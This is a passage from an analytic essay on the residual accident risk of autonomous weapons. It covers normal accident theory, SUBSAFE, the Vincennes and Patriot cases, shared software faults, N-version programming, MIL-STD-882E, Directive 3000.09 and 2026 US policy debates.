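The probability of an accident may also fall as engineers repair faults. The chance of never having an accident is then (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) and so on, where p₁ is the probability in the first year, p₂ in the second, and each is below one. This product stays above zero if and only if the yearly probabilities fall fast enough to add up to a finite total. The following table starts from an invented 10% chance in the first year.

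| Yearly chance of an accident | Within 10 years | Within 40 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 65% | 99% | almost 100% | certain |
| Halves every year | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 10% divided by the number of the year | 26% | 35% | 41% | certain |
| Halves every year but returns to 10% every fourth year | 42% | 86% | 99% | certain |

In the second row, an accident is not inevitable even over unlimited time. In the third row, an accident is certain eventually, but the chance of one is still only 41% after a century.

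To achieve the result in the second row, engineers have to use tests, analysis and near misses to find dangerous faults before they cause accidents. The Bishop–Bloomfield model assumes that engineers remove each fault after its first failure. If that failure is a mistaken attack, the repair prevents a repeat but not the first accident.

The last row is the most realistic for weapons that keep changing. The Patriot entered service in 1984, and under the first tactical guidance crews were not to use its automatic mode. From 1988 the Army upgraded it to shoot at ballistic missiles, and in 1991 crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. More versions followed, and according to DOT&E, the Army tested one of them, Post Deployment Build-7, from May 2012 to January 2013, including with regression tests. Each new version can bring new faults, and a new enemy or theatre of war can trigger old ones,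 so p may rise again after years of decline.

Over many such cycles, a constant average is a fair approximation, and the arithmetic supports Scharre's argument. But the result depends heavily on the starting value. If each cycle began at 0.1% instead of 10%, the chance of an accident within 40 years would be about 2%. Normal accident theory doesn't provide this value, and Scharre writes that people often can't predict the rate accurately in advance.

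Exposures also aren't independent if every battery runs the same software, so accidents would tend to cluster. The chance of at least one accident could be lower than the formula gives, but more people might die if one happened.

### Organisations that rarely have accidents

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Examples include aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. In Ding's summary, these organisations defer to experienced people whatever their rank, learn from small failures, and centralise or decentralise authority as the situation requires. This flexible authority is an answer to Perrow's dilemma, because a carrier's crew can follow strict orders in routine work and still let a junior sailor stop a landing.

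The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has one of the best records of preventing accidents. The Navy set it up after USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. SUBSAFE covers the parts that keep seawater out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. Shipyards have to document the material and workmanship of each part, auditors check them, and engineers who don't answer to the project's manager can refuse certification.

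From 1915 to 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which didn't have full certification under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. The drop is too large to be luck, but submarines also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE can't account for all of it.

Even this record can't show that a loss is impossible. Suppose, as a rough guess, that certified submarines have served for 5,000 years in total. By the 3/n rule, the record would still be compatible with a loss rate as high as one submarine per 1,700 years of service, or about one every 24 years for a fleet of 70.

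SUBSAFE also achieves its record by covering a narrow set of risks. It doesn't cover navigation errors, and US submarines struck undersea mountains in 2005 and 2021, with the first collision killing a sailor. Inspectors can examine welds and valves, which face a predictable hazard in seawater. Targeting software changes much faster than these parts, and enemies look for weaknesses in it.

An autonomous weapon also removes some of what makes these organisations reliable. They depend on experienced people at the scene who notice that something is odd and depart from the procedure, and nobody can do that inside a munition that is out of contact. An army could still apply the same discipline when it develops and maintains the weapon and decides whether to launch it. But Ding notes that researchers have often studied high reliability in settings where safety didn't have to compete with other goals,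 such as carrier flights outside combat. In combat, a Patriot crew that waits too long for more information may die if the incoming missile is real.

### Decisions made years earlier

Both theories are about how armies run a system once they have it. Ding thinks accidents start earlier, with how the system was bought and developed. The US military has long used a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements first, contractors design and write the software, and users try it near the end. By then a basic change is expensive, so crews have to use the system with its flaws.

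Ding's best evidence concerns USS Vincennes, a warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments themselves. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, had argued in the mid-1970s for adding an indicator that showed this, because he had used similar systems in the Vietnam War. He told Ding that the Navy discussed the requirements document with the contractor in a single meeting of a few hours.

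Ding finds a similar pattern in the Patriot shootdowns and in the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The McCain's touch-screen controls let crew members in different places take over the steering, which caused confusion. The Navy hadn't consulted its own specialists in designing equipment for users. In a Navy survey afterwards, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

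For contrast, he describes the software that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. An Air Force team had developed it in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded it, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

The case studies show convincingly how a bad purchase can lead to an accident, but they are weaker evidence that a different process would lead to fewer. The Kabul software did well for 17 days, and it planned flights, so a mistake would have been far less serious than a wrong missile launch. The waterfall process was the military's usual way of developing software, so it also produced many systems that worked, including the Patriots that stopped nine ballistic missiles. Ding doesn't compare the two processes' accident rates.

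Leveson also blames decisions in development and management, but she recommends nearly the opposite of short cycles. She calls it nonsensical to start building a safety-critical system before engineers have worked out its requirements, and she cites the Space Shuttle's software as proof that the careful method works. Engineers could combine the two approaches by showing crews a mock-up of the display while still writing the requirements, and writing no flight software until the requirements are settled. Ding himself doubts that continuous releases suit nuclear command systems.

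Leveson's larger disagreement is with the claim that accidents are inevitable. She accepts that nobody can anticipate everything a modern system might do. But she considers much of its complexity unnecessary, and she finds that major losses such as the Columbia shuttle and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig owe at least as much to poor management as to technical flaws. Her counterexample is the protection against accidental nuclear explosions, which relies on simple mechanical devices and which designers have kept free of software. No US nuclear weapon has ever caused such an explosion, even in a plane crash.

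The Patriot's automatic mode is a good test of her view. According to Hawley, engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles in an all-out war, and included it partly because it was available. That history suggests needless complexity, but Hawley also writes that engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complicated for people to control directly, so the Army couldn't have removed the mode without losing much of the defence against Scuds. It could have given operators more points at which to intervene and trained them better, but after 1991 it reduced their training and experience.

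Perrow's view is compatible with treating complexity as a choice. In a passage quoted by Scharre, he writes that people must accept the risks of complex, tightly coupled systems, shut them down or "radically redesign them". On this reading, accidents are inevitable only if an army decides to build such a weapon and keep it in service.

### Whether any evidence could refute the theory

Critics have long complained that Perrow's theory is hard to test, because any accident in a complex system counts as confirmation and 30 years without one can be dismissed as too short a time. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that complexity and coupling are too vaguely defined for people to agree on which systems have them. This vagueness makes it easy for an analyst who already knows about an accident to find both.

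Scharre's examples of normal accidents also include the Challenger disaster of 1986, in which a seal in one of the space shuttle's boosters failed. Engineers had warned about the seals before the launch, and Perrow himself blamed management, not an unforeseeable interaction. Counting accidents with known causes as normal makes the category so broad that it is hard to think of an accident it would exclude.

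In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tried to test Perrow's theory fairly against high-reliability theory, using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many more close calls than an optimist would expect, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. But none had led to an accidental nuclear war, and a defender of high-reliability theory can point out that something stopped each one.

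The theory does make one testable prediction, which is that complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents for the same amount of use than simpler or looser systems that do the same job. Airliners are a difficult case for the theory, because their accident rate has fallen a great deal over several decades while they have become more complex and more automated. To test the prediction on weapons, researchers would have to rate each weapon's complexity and coupling before looking at its accidents, and know how often armies had used it. Armies seldom publish records of use, and few exist for autonomous weapons.

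## How large the remaining risk is and how it can be limited

If nobody can reduce the probability of an accident to zero, an army has to estimate how many accidents to expect and how bad the worst could be. These are separate questions, because a weapon that rarely fails can still cause a disaster.

### How many accidents to expect

The expected number of accidents is the probability of an accident per exposure times the number of exposures. Suppose a munition has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking each non-target it encounters. Over a million such encounters, the expected number of wrong attacks is 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100. If the encounters are independent, the actual number will be between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time.

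The probability means little until someone defines the exposure, such as one radar encounter or one flight. If the munition picks up 50 friendly or civilian radars on each flight, the million encounters take 20,000 flights, and the risk is about 1 in 200 per flight. The manufacturer could advertise the risk per encounter and a critic could quote the higher risk per flight, and both would be right. For the same reason, the Patriot's record looked very different depending on the denominator.

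Safer weapons can cause more accidents if armies use them more. If a new munition is a tenth as likely as the old one to attack the wrong object, but is so cheap that the army flies it 20 times as often, the number of accidents doubles.

### A thousand weapons with the same fault

Suppose an army launches 1,000 weapons, each with a 0.001 probability of attacking its own side. The weapons might fail independently, or they might run identical software under identical conditions, so that either all of them fail or none does.

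| | Independent failures | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no weapon fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that 10 or more fail | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10^3000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The expected number is the same for both fleets, but the first will probably lose a vehicle or two to its own weapons, while the second could lose a brigade in an afternoon. If the army repeats the operation 100 times, the second fleet has about a 10% chance of at least one such disaster.

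Real fleets lie somewhere in between, since some failures come from a worn part in one weapon and others from a fault in every copy. Suppose a tenth of the 0.001 comes from shared causes. Over 100 operations, the army would then see about 90 single failures and face a 1% chance of a mass failure. After investigating the 90 failures, officers might be confident that they know how the weapon fails, but they would have learned almost nothing about the shared fault.

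Scharre regards this as a key difference between software and people. A soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. That is mostly right, though training can give people a shared fault too, as when the Army taught all its Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system.

### Four weapons that hunt radars

How much harm a failure does depends on the weapon's damage potential. Scharre derives this from the warhead and the kind of target, the speed of attacks, the ammunition, the range, and the time until a person can step in. He then compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting software. Two of them exist, and two were hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose the software in all four begins to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones:

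| Weapon | Who picks the individual radar | Time available to find a wrong target | Wrong attacks possible after one human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person | About 4.5 minutes of flight | 1 |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | Software | More than 2.5 hours | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous drone with missiles (hypothetical) | A person, before each attack | One missile's short flight | 1 |
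| Fully autonomous drone with missiles (hypothetical) | Software | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

A Harpy can destroy no more than a HARM can, but it searches a wide area for much longer, so it is more likely to come across a friendly radar. The operator can stop launching more Harpies after the first mistake but may not be able to call back those already in the air. A HARM can also hit the wrong target. In 1999, one that NATO fired during the Kosovo war hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, in neutral Bulgaria.

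A simple formula shows why the autonomous drone is the most dangerous of the four. Let m be the number of missiles it carries, g the minutes between attacks, and t the minutes from the first wrong attack until someone stops the drone. The number of wrong attacks is the smaller of

- m
- 1 + t/g, with t/g rounded down

If the drone has 6 missiles and attacks every 10 minutes, and the operator needs 25 minutes to stop it, it makes 3 wrong attacks. If nobody can reach it, it makes 6. Twelve such drones with the same fault would make 36 wrong attacks, or 72 if nobody can reach them. The semi-autonomous drone would make one, provided the operator learns of the mistake before approving the next attack.

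The formula leaves out one danger that Scharre takes seriously. Because a drone can return, an army may send it on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting has begun. If the drone attacks a real enemy radar, it may start a war even though its target recognition worked perfectly. An army wouldn't send a Harpy on patrol, because launching one is already a decision to attack.

### Limits that hold when the software is wrong

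Some limits on an autonomous weapon reduce the damage even if its targeting software is wrong and nobody knows why. A run-time monitor can enforce several of these limits, but they are most dependable when enforced by a person or by the capacity of the fuel tank or battery. All of them put the army at some disadvantage in combat.

**Human approval.** If a person recognises four in five wrong targets before approving an attack, the 100 wrong attacks fall to 20. The person also limits the harm from faults shared by many weapons by refusing further attacks after the first mistake. Both benefits shrink if the person sees only what the faulty software displays, as in the Tornado shootdown. Approval needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it takes time. At 30 seconds per decision, one operator needs more than eight hours to approve 1,000 attacks. An army that wants to overwhelm an air defence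 with that many attacks in ten minutes would need 50 operators and 1,000 working links.

**Time and area.** If a munition encounters other radars at a steady rate, cutting its flight from two and a half hours to half an hour removes four fifths of the chances for a mistake. A limit on area also reduces those chances, but it depends on the weapon having its correct position. In the invented case, the munition had the wrong position, so the commander's box didn't protect the allied radar crew. A small fuel tank would protect a city 200 kilometres away whatever the software calculated, but it would not have helped over 6 kilometres. Shorter flights also miss more targets. Munitions loiter to outlast enemy crews that switch off their radars, but a crew that expects the munition to run out of fuel after half an hour can leave its radar off until then.

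A munition with only one warhead can make only one wrong attack. But to destroy twelve radars, an army has to buy and launch twelve of them, when two drones with six missiles each might be enough. The one-warhead limit also protects less than it seems to, because twelve munitions with the same fault can still make twelve wrong attacks.

**Self-deactivation.** International rules already require some landmines to deactivate themselves. Under the 1996 version of the UN protocol on mines, at most 10% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, a backup with a 1% failure rate is enough, because 10% × 1% = 0.1%. An autonomous weapon on the seabed could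 use a similar battery, but it would be useless in a war that began after the battery died, and the battery would not prevent mistakes before then.

**Gradual fielding** limits how many weapons fail if ordinary use triggers a shared fault. An army can give ten weapons to one unit, wait some months, then issue 100, and only then the rest, so that a fault triggered in the first stage affects ten weapons instead of 1,000. A commander can do the same within one mission by launching a single munition and watching what it hits before sending the other eleven. Launching one munition first gives up surprise, and issuing weapons slowly leaves an army short of them if war comes early. Both methods also fail against a patient enemy, who has every reason to hide a way of deceiving the weapon until the whole fleet is in use.

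Several of these limits conflict with other precautions, so no single set of limits is safest for every weapon. Approval and recall need a radio link, which an army might want to cut to keep hackers out. Commanders facing a longer approval queue may set a larger operating area and let the software decide.

### Whether different programs fail differently

To avoid the shared failures that identical software can cause, an army could have several teams write the targeting program separately. Two versions could run in different halves of the fleet, or each weapon could run three and act on the majority result. Engineers had long assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, and John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in a 1986 experiment.

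Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification and told them not to work together. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. To be accepted, it had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

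The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to only about 130 such inputs, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

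Voting still helped a good deal. From the published counts, one can calculate that a randomly chosen group of three programs would have had at least two wrong members on about 37 of the million inputs. That failure rate is 19 times lower than a single program's, but it would have been more than 600 times lower if the programs had failed independently.

The explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had put this into a mathematical model the year before. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, any program fails on a tenth of those, and no program fails on the rest. Then:

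- one program fails on 1% × 10% = 1 in 1,000 inputs
- if failures were independent, two would fail together on 1 in 1,000,000
- in fact they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% = 1 in 10,000

The teams don't have to copy each other or even make the same mistake. They only have to find the same inputs difficult.

Algirdas Avizienis, who developed the method of multiple versions at UCLA, and several colleagues objected that students without a proper industrial process were a poor test of it. In their own experiments, which had stricter rules for the teams, they found few shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that diversity was useless. Their reply seems right. The experiment doesn't show how often professional teams would fail together, but anyone who multiplies two failure rates now has to justify doing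 so.

Suppose half the weapons in the fleet of 1,000 run program A, half run program B, and each program has a 0.001 chance of a failure that affects every weapon running it. If A and B fail together ten times as often as independence predicts, roughly as in the experiment, the chance that all 1,000 weapons fail falls from 1 in 1,000 with a single program to 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least 500 fail about doubles, to 1 in 500, because either program can fail. The expected number of failures stays at one. Using two programs therefore makes sense for an army that could survive losing control of half its weapons but not all of them.

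Developing two separate programs requires two teams and two sets of tests, and leaves half as much experience with each program. Both teams would also start from the same specification. If it describes an enemy radar by two numbers, both programs will destroy a weather radar that matches them.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

An official eventually has to sign to accept the remaining risk. The US military uses the 2012 safety standard MIL-STD-882E, under which engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the worst credible accident and by its probability over the life of one item. The standard gives the percentages below as an example.

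| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

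The "catastrophic" category includes any death and any loss of at least $10 million. The higher the risk, the more senior the person who has to accept it. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, the executive above that manager can accept a serious one, and only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high one. A representative of the future users must also agree to serious and high risks.

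A munition with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing an allied soldier would count as "remote" and "catastrophic", so its risk would be rated "serious". These categories are awkwardly broad for autonomous weapons. The highest probability in the "remote" category is a thousand times the lowest, so the munition could become a hundred times safer without changing its rating. The matrix also has no higher severity category for multiple deaths, so it gives the same rating to a fault that kills one soldier and an equally likely fault that makes 1,000 munitions attack at once.

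The standard also states that the probability of a software failure is hard to determine and can't be estimated from past data. Engineers therefore rate software by how much control it has instead of how likely it is to fail. The highest of five categories, "autonomous", is for software that controls dangerous hardware when nobody can intervene in time to prevent an accident. If such software could kill someone, the developers have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. If they skip this work, the standard classifies the risk as high.

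It is sensible to scrutinize targeting software the most and the maintenance log the least. But the official who signs off at the end knows what work the engineers did, not whether the weapon will attack the wrong target once in 1,000 missions or once in a million.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons adds its own rules. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It sets conditions that developers and commanders have to meet:

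- **Validation.** Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software and test the weapon realistically, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator.
- **Retesting.** After a change, testers must repeat the software tests to check that the safety features still work, with automated tools where feasible. They must also test any new state in which the weapon can now operate.
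- **Cybersecurity.** The design must include protection against tampering and intrusion, in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or an intruder could do. For system safety, the directive refers to MIL-STD-882E.
- **Senior review.** Three of the department's most senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research at the first review and the one for acquisition at the second.

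According to the Department of Defense's summary, one condition for these reviews is that the weapon system show appropriate performance and reliability "under realistic conditions". The 2023 version of the guidance created a working group to support the senior reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Breaking Defense reported that it also added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions for officials.

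The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle. This exemption covers much of what armies already use. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no maximum rate of wrong attacks, so the reviewers decide what level of reliability is "appropriate".

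### Whether the directive has changed

On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive, and that deadline passed on 3 September. No revised version appeared in the public record by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. But a revision may have been approved without an announcement, as happened with the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, which was approved in April and became public two months later through Bloomberg.

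The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also demands rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. It gave the military and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI. Whether the update weakens the directive will depend on which tests officials consider unnecessary.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary a week later to warn that weaker reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) adds that if an autonomous weapon kills civilians in an allied country, that country may close its bases to American forces. An enemy could therefore manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident, and a single attack on the wrong target might be enough to close the bases.

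Congress has considered putting the rules into law so that the Pentagon couldn't relax them alone. The draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June would do this for the review process and test criteria (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That may be its most useful provision, because without such records nobody can estimate the accident rates that the rest of the argument depends on. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

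### Who will do the testing

According to NDTV, the new targeting doctrine says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. With no person to catch mistakes, the military would need stronger evidence that the software works. The doctrine therefore increases the need for testing, although it doesn't set test requirements.

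The Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to judge this evidence, had lost about half its civilian positions by January 2026. The administration then asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two thirds, according to Liang. The Senate bill would make the same office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. Those tests are among the most difficult, and the office could hardly do more of them with a third of its budget.

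Oversight of AI elsewhere in the department also looks limited. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the congressional auditors at GAO on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in service. Three of the ten positions in the division that teaches the guidelines were filled in February. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the finding on monitoring matters because that is how an army would notice a shared fault during gradual fielding.

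Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September that he wanted a new four-star command for drones and other autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, plans for it to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. Support in Congress was doubtful in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

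The plans would bring testers and buyers closer together. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that the office coordinating the department's spending on autonomy will also handle development tests, and that a task force that trains units and deploys the weapons will handle operational tests. The Senate has proposed a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. People who want a weapon in service quickly would then help decide whether it is ready. They also know best how soldiers will use it, so they could find faults that a distant office would miss. The arrangement would still need an independent check, which used to be the test office's job.

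The project's leaders plan to use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems the military buys in quantity, according to a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is a good way to learn whether a weapon hits what it should, but a much weaker way to detect rare mistakes. By the 3/n rule, even 300 missions without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 100. Waiting until combat to discover a shared fault is also dangerous.

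In a memo on defences against drones signed on 28 September, Hegseth told commanders to count delay as a risk and forbade the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Counting delay is reasonable, because enemy drones kill soldiers who are still waiting for a defence to be approved. The rule on repeat reviews is safe only if people recognise material changes. In 1991, the Patriot's developers knew that crews were now using it against missiles, but did not know that they were leaving it on for days, which was also a material change.

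### Human error or prohibition

People who accept that some accident risk will remain still disagree about what to do. Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons don't have to be perfect, only better than the soldiers they replace. The United States similarly argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties. If, for example, soldiers attack the wrong target in one of 1,000 encounters and software does so in one of 10,000, using soldiers instead of software results in 900 more wrong attacks per million encounters.

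Arkin's argument is strong if the two rates are known, but nobody has published them for comparable missions. It also compares the software with an unaided soldier. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, compares it instead with a soldier who uses the same software and approves each attack. When there is time for approval and the link works, the soldier can catch some of the software's mistakes and stop a shared failure, so better software should be used to help soldiers before it is used to replace them. Arkin's case is strongest when approval is impossible, such as when a volley of missiles leaves no time for it or heavy jamming cuts the link.

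Human Rights Watch calls the 2023 directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks, and it campaigns for a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wants them banned. Accidents are only part of their concern. They would object to a machine that decides to kill even if it never made a mistake, so no test result could resolve their objection.

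Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, objects on narrower grounds. NDTV reports that his company fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that its technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Demonstrating that the technology had become reliable enough would remove this objection.

Residual risk alone is a weak reason for a general ban on autonomous weapons, because it would also rule out unguided artillery, which misses far more often. The best reason to treat accidents with autonomous weapons as worse is that a shared fault could make many of them attack their own side at once, which no artillery crew could do with its guns. But that reason applies to large fleets that nobody can recall, and much less to a single munition over empty sea. It therefore supports prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting others. The International Committee of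 the Red Cross proposed roughly this in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and limit the rest in time, area and type of target.

Many states in the UN talks favour this two-part approach. Austria has led the effort for binding rules, while Russia holds that existing law is enough. In November 2025, a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5, with the United States and Russia against, for a resolution urging the negotiators to complete the elements of an agreement with a view to formal negotiations. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and their expert group had to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one state can block negotiations there.
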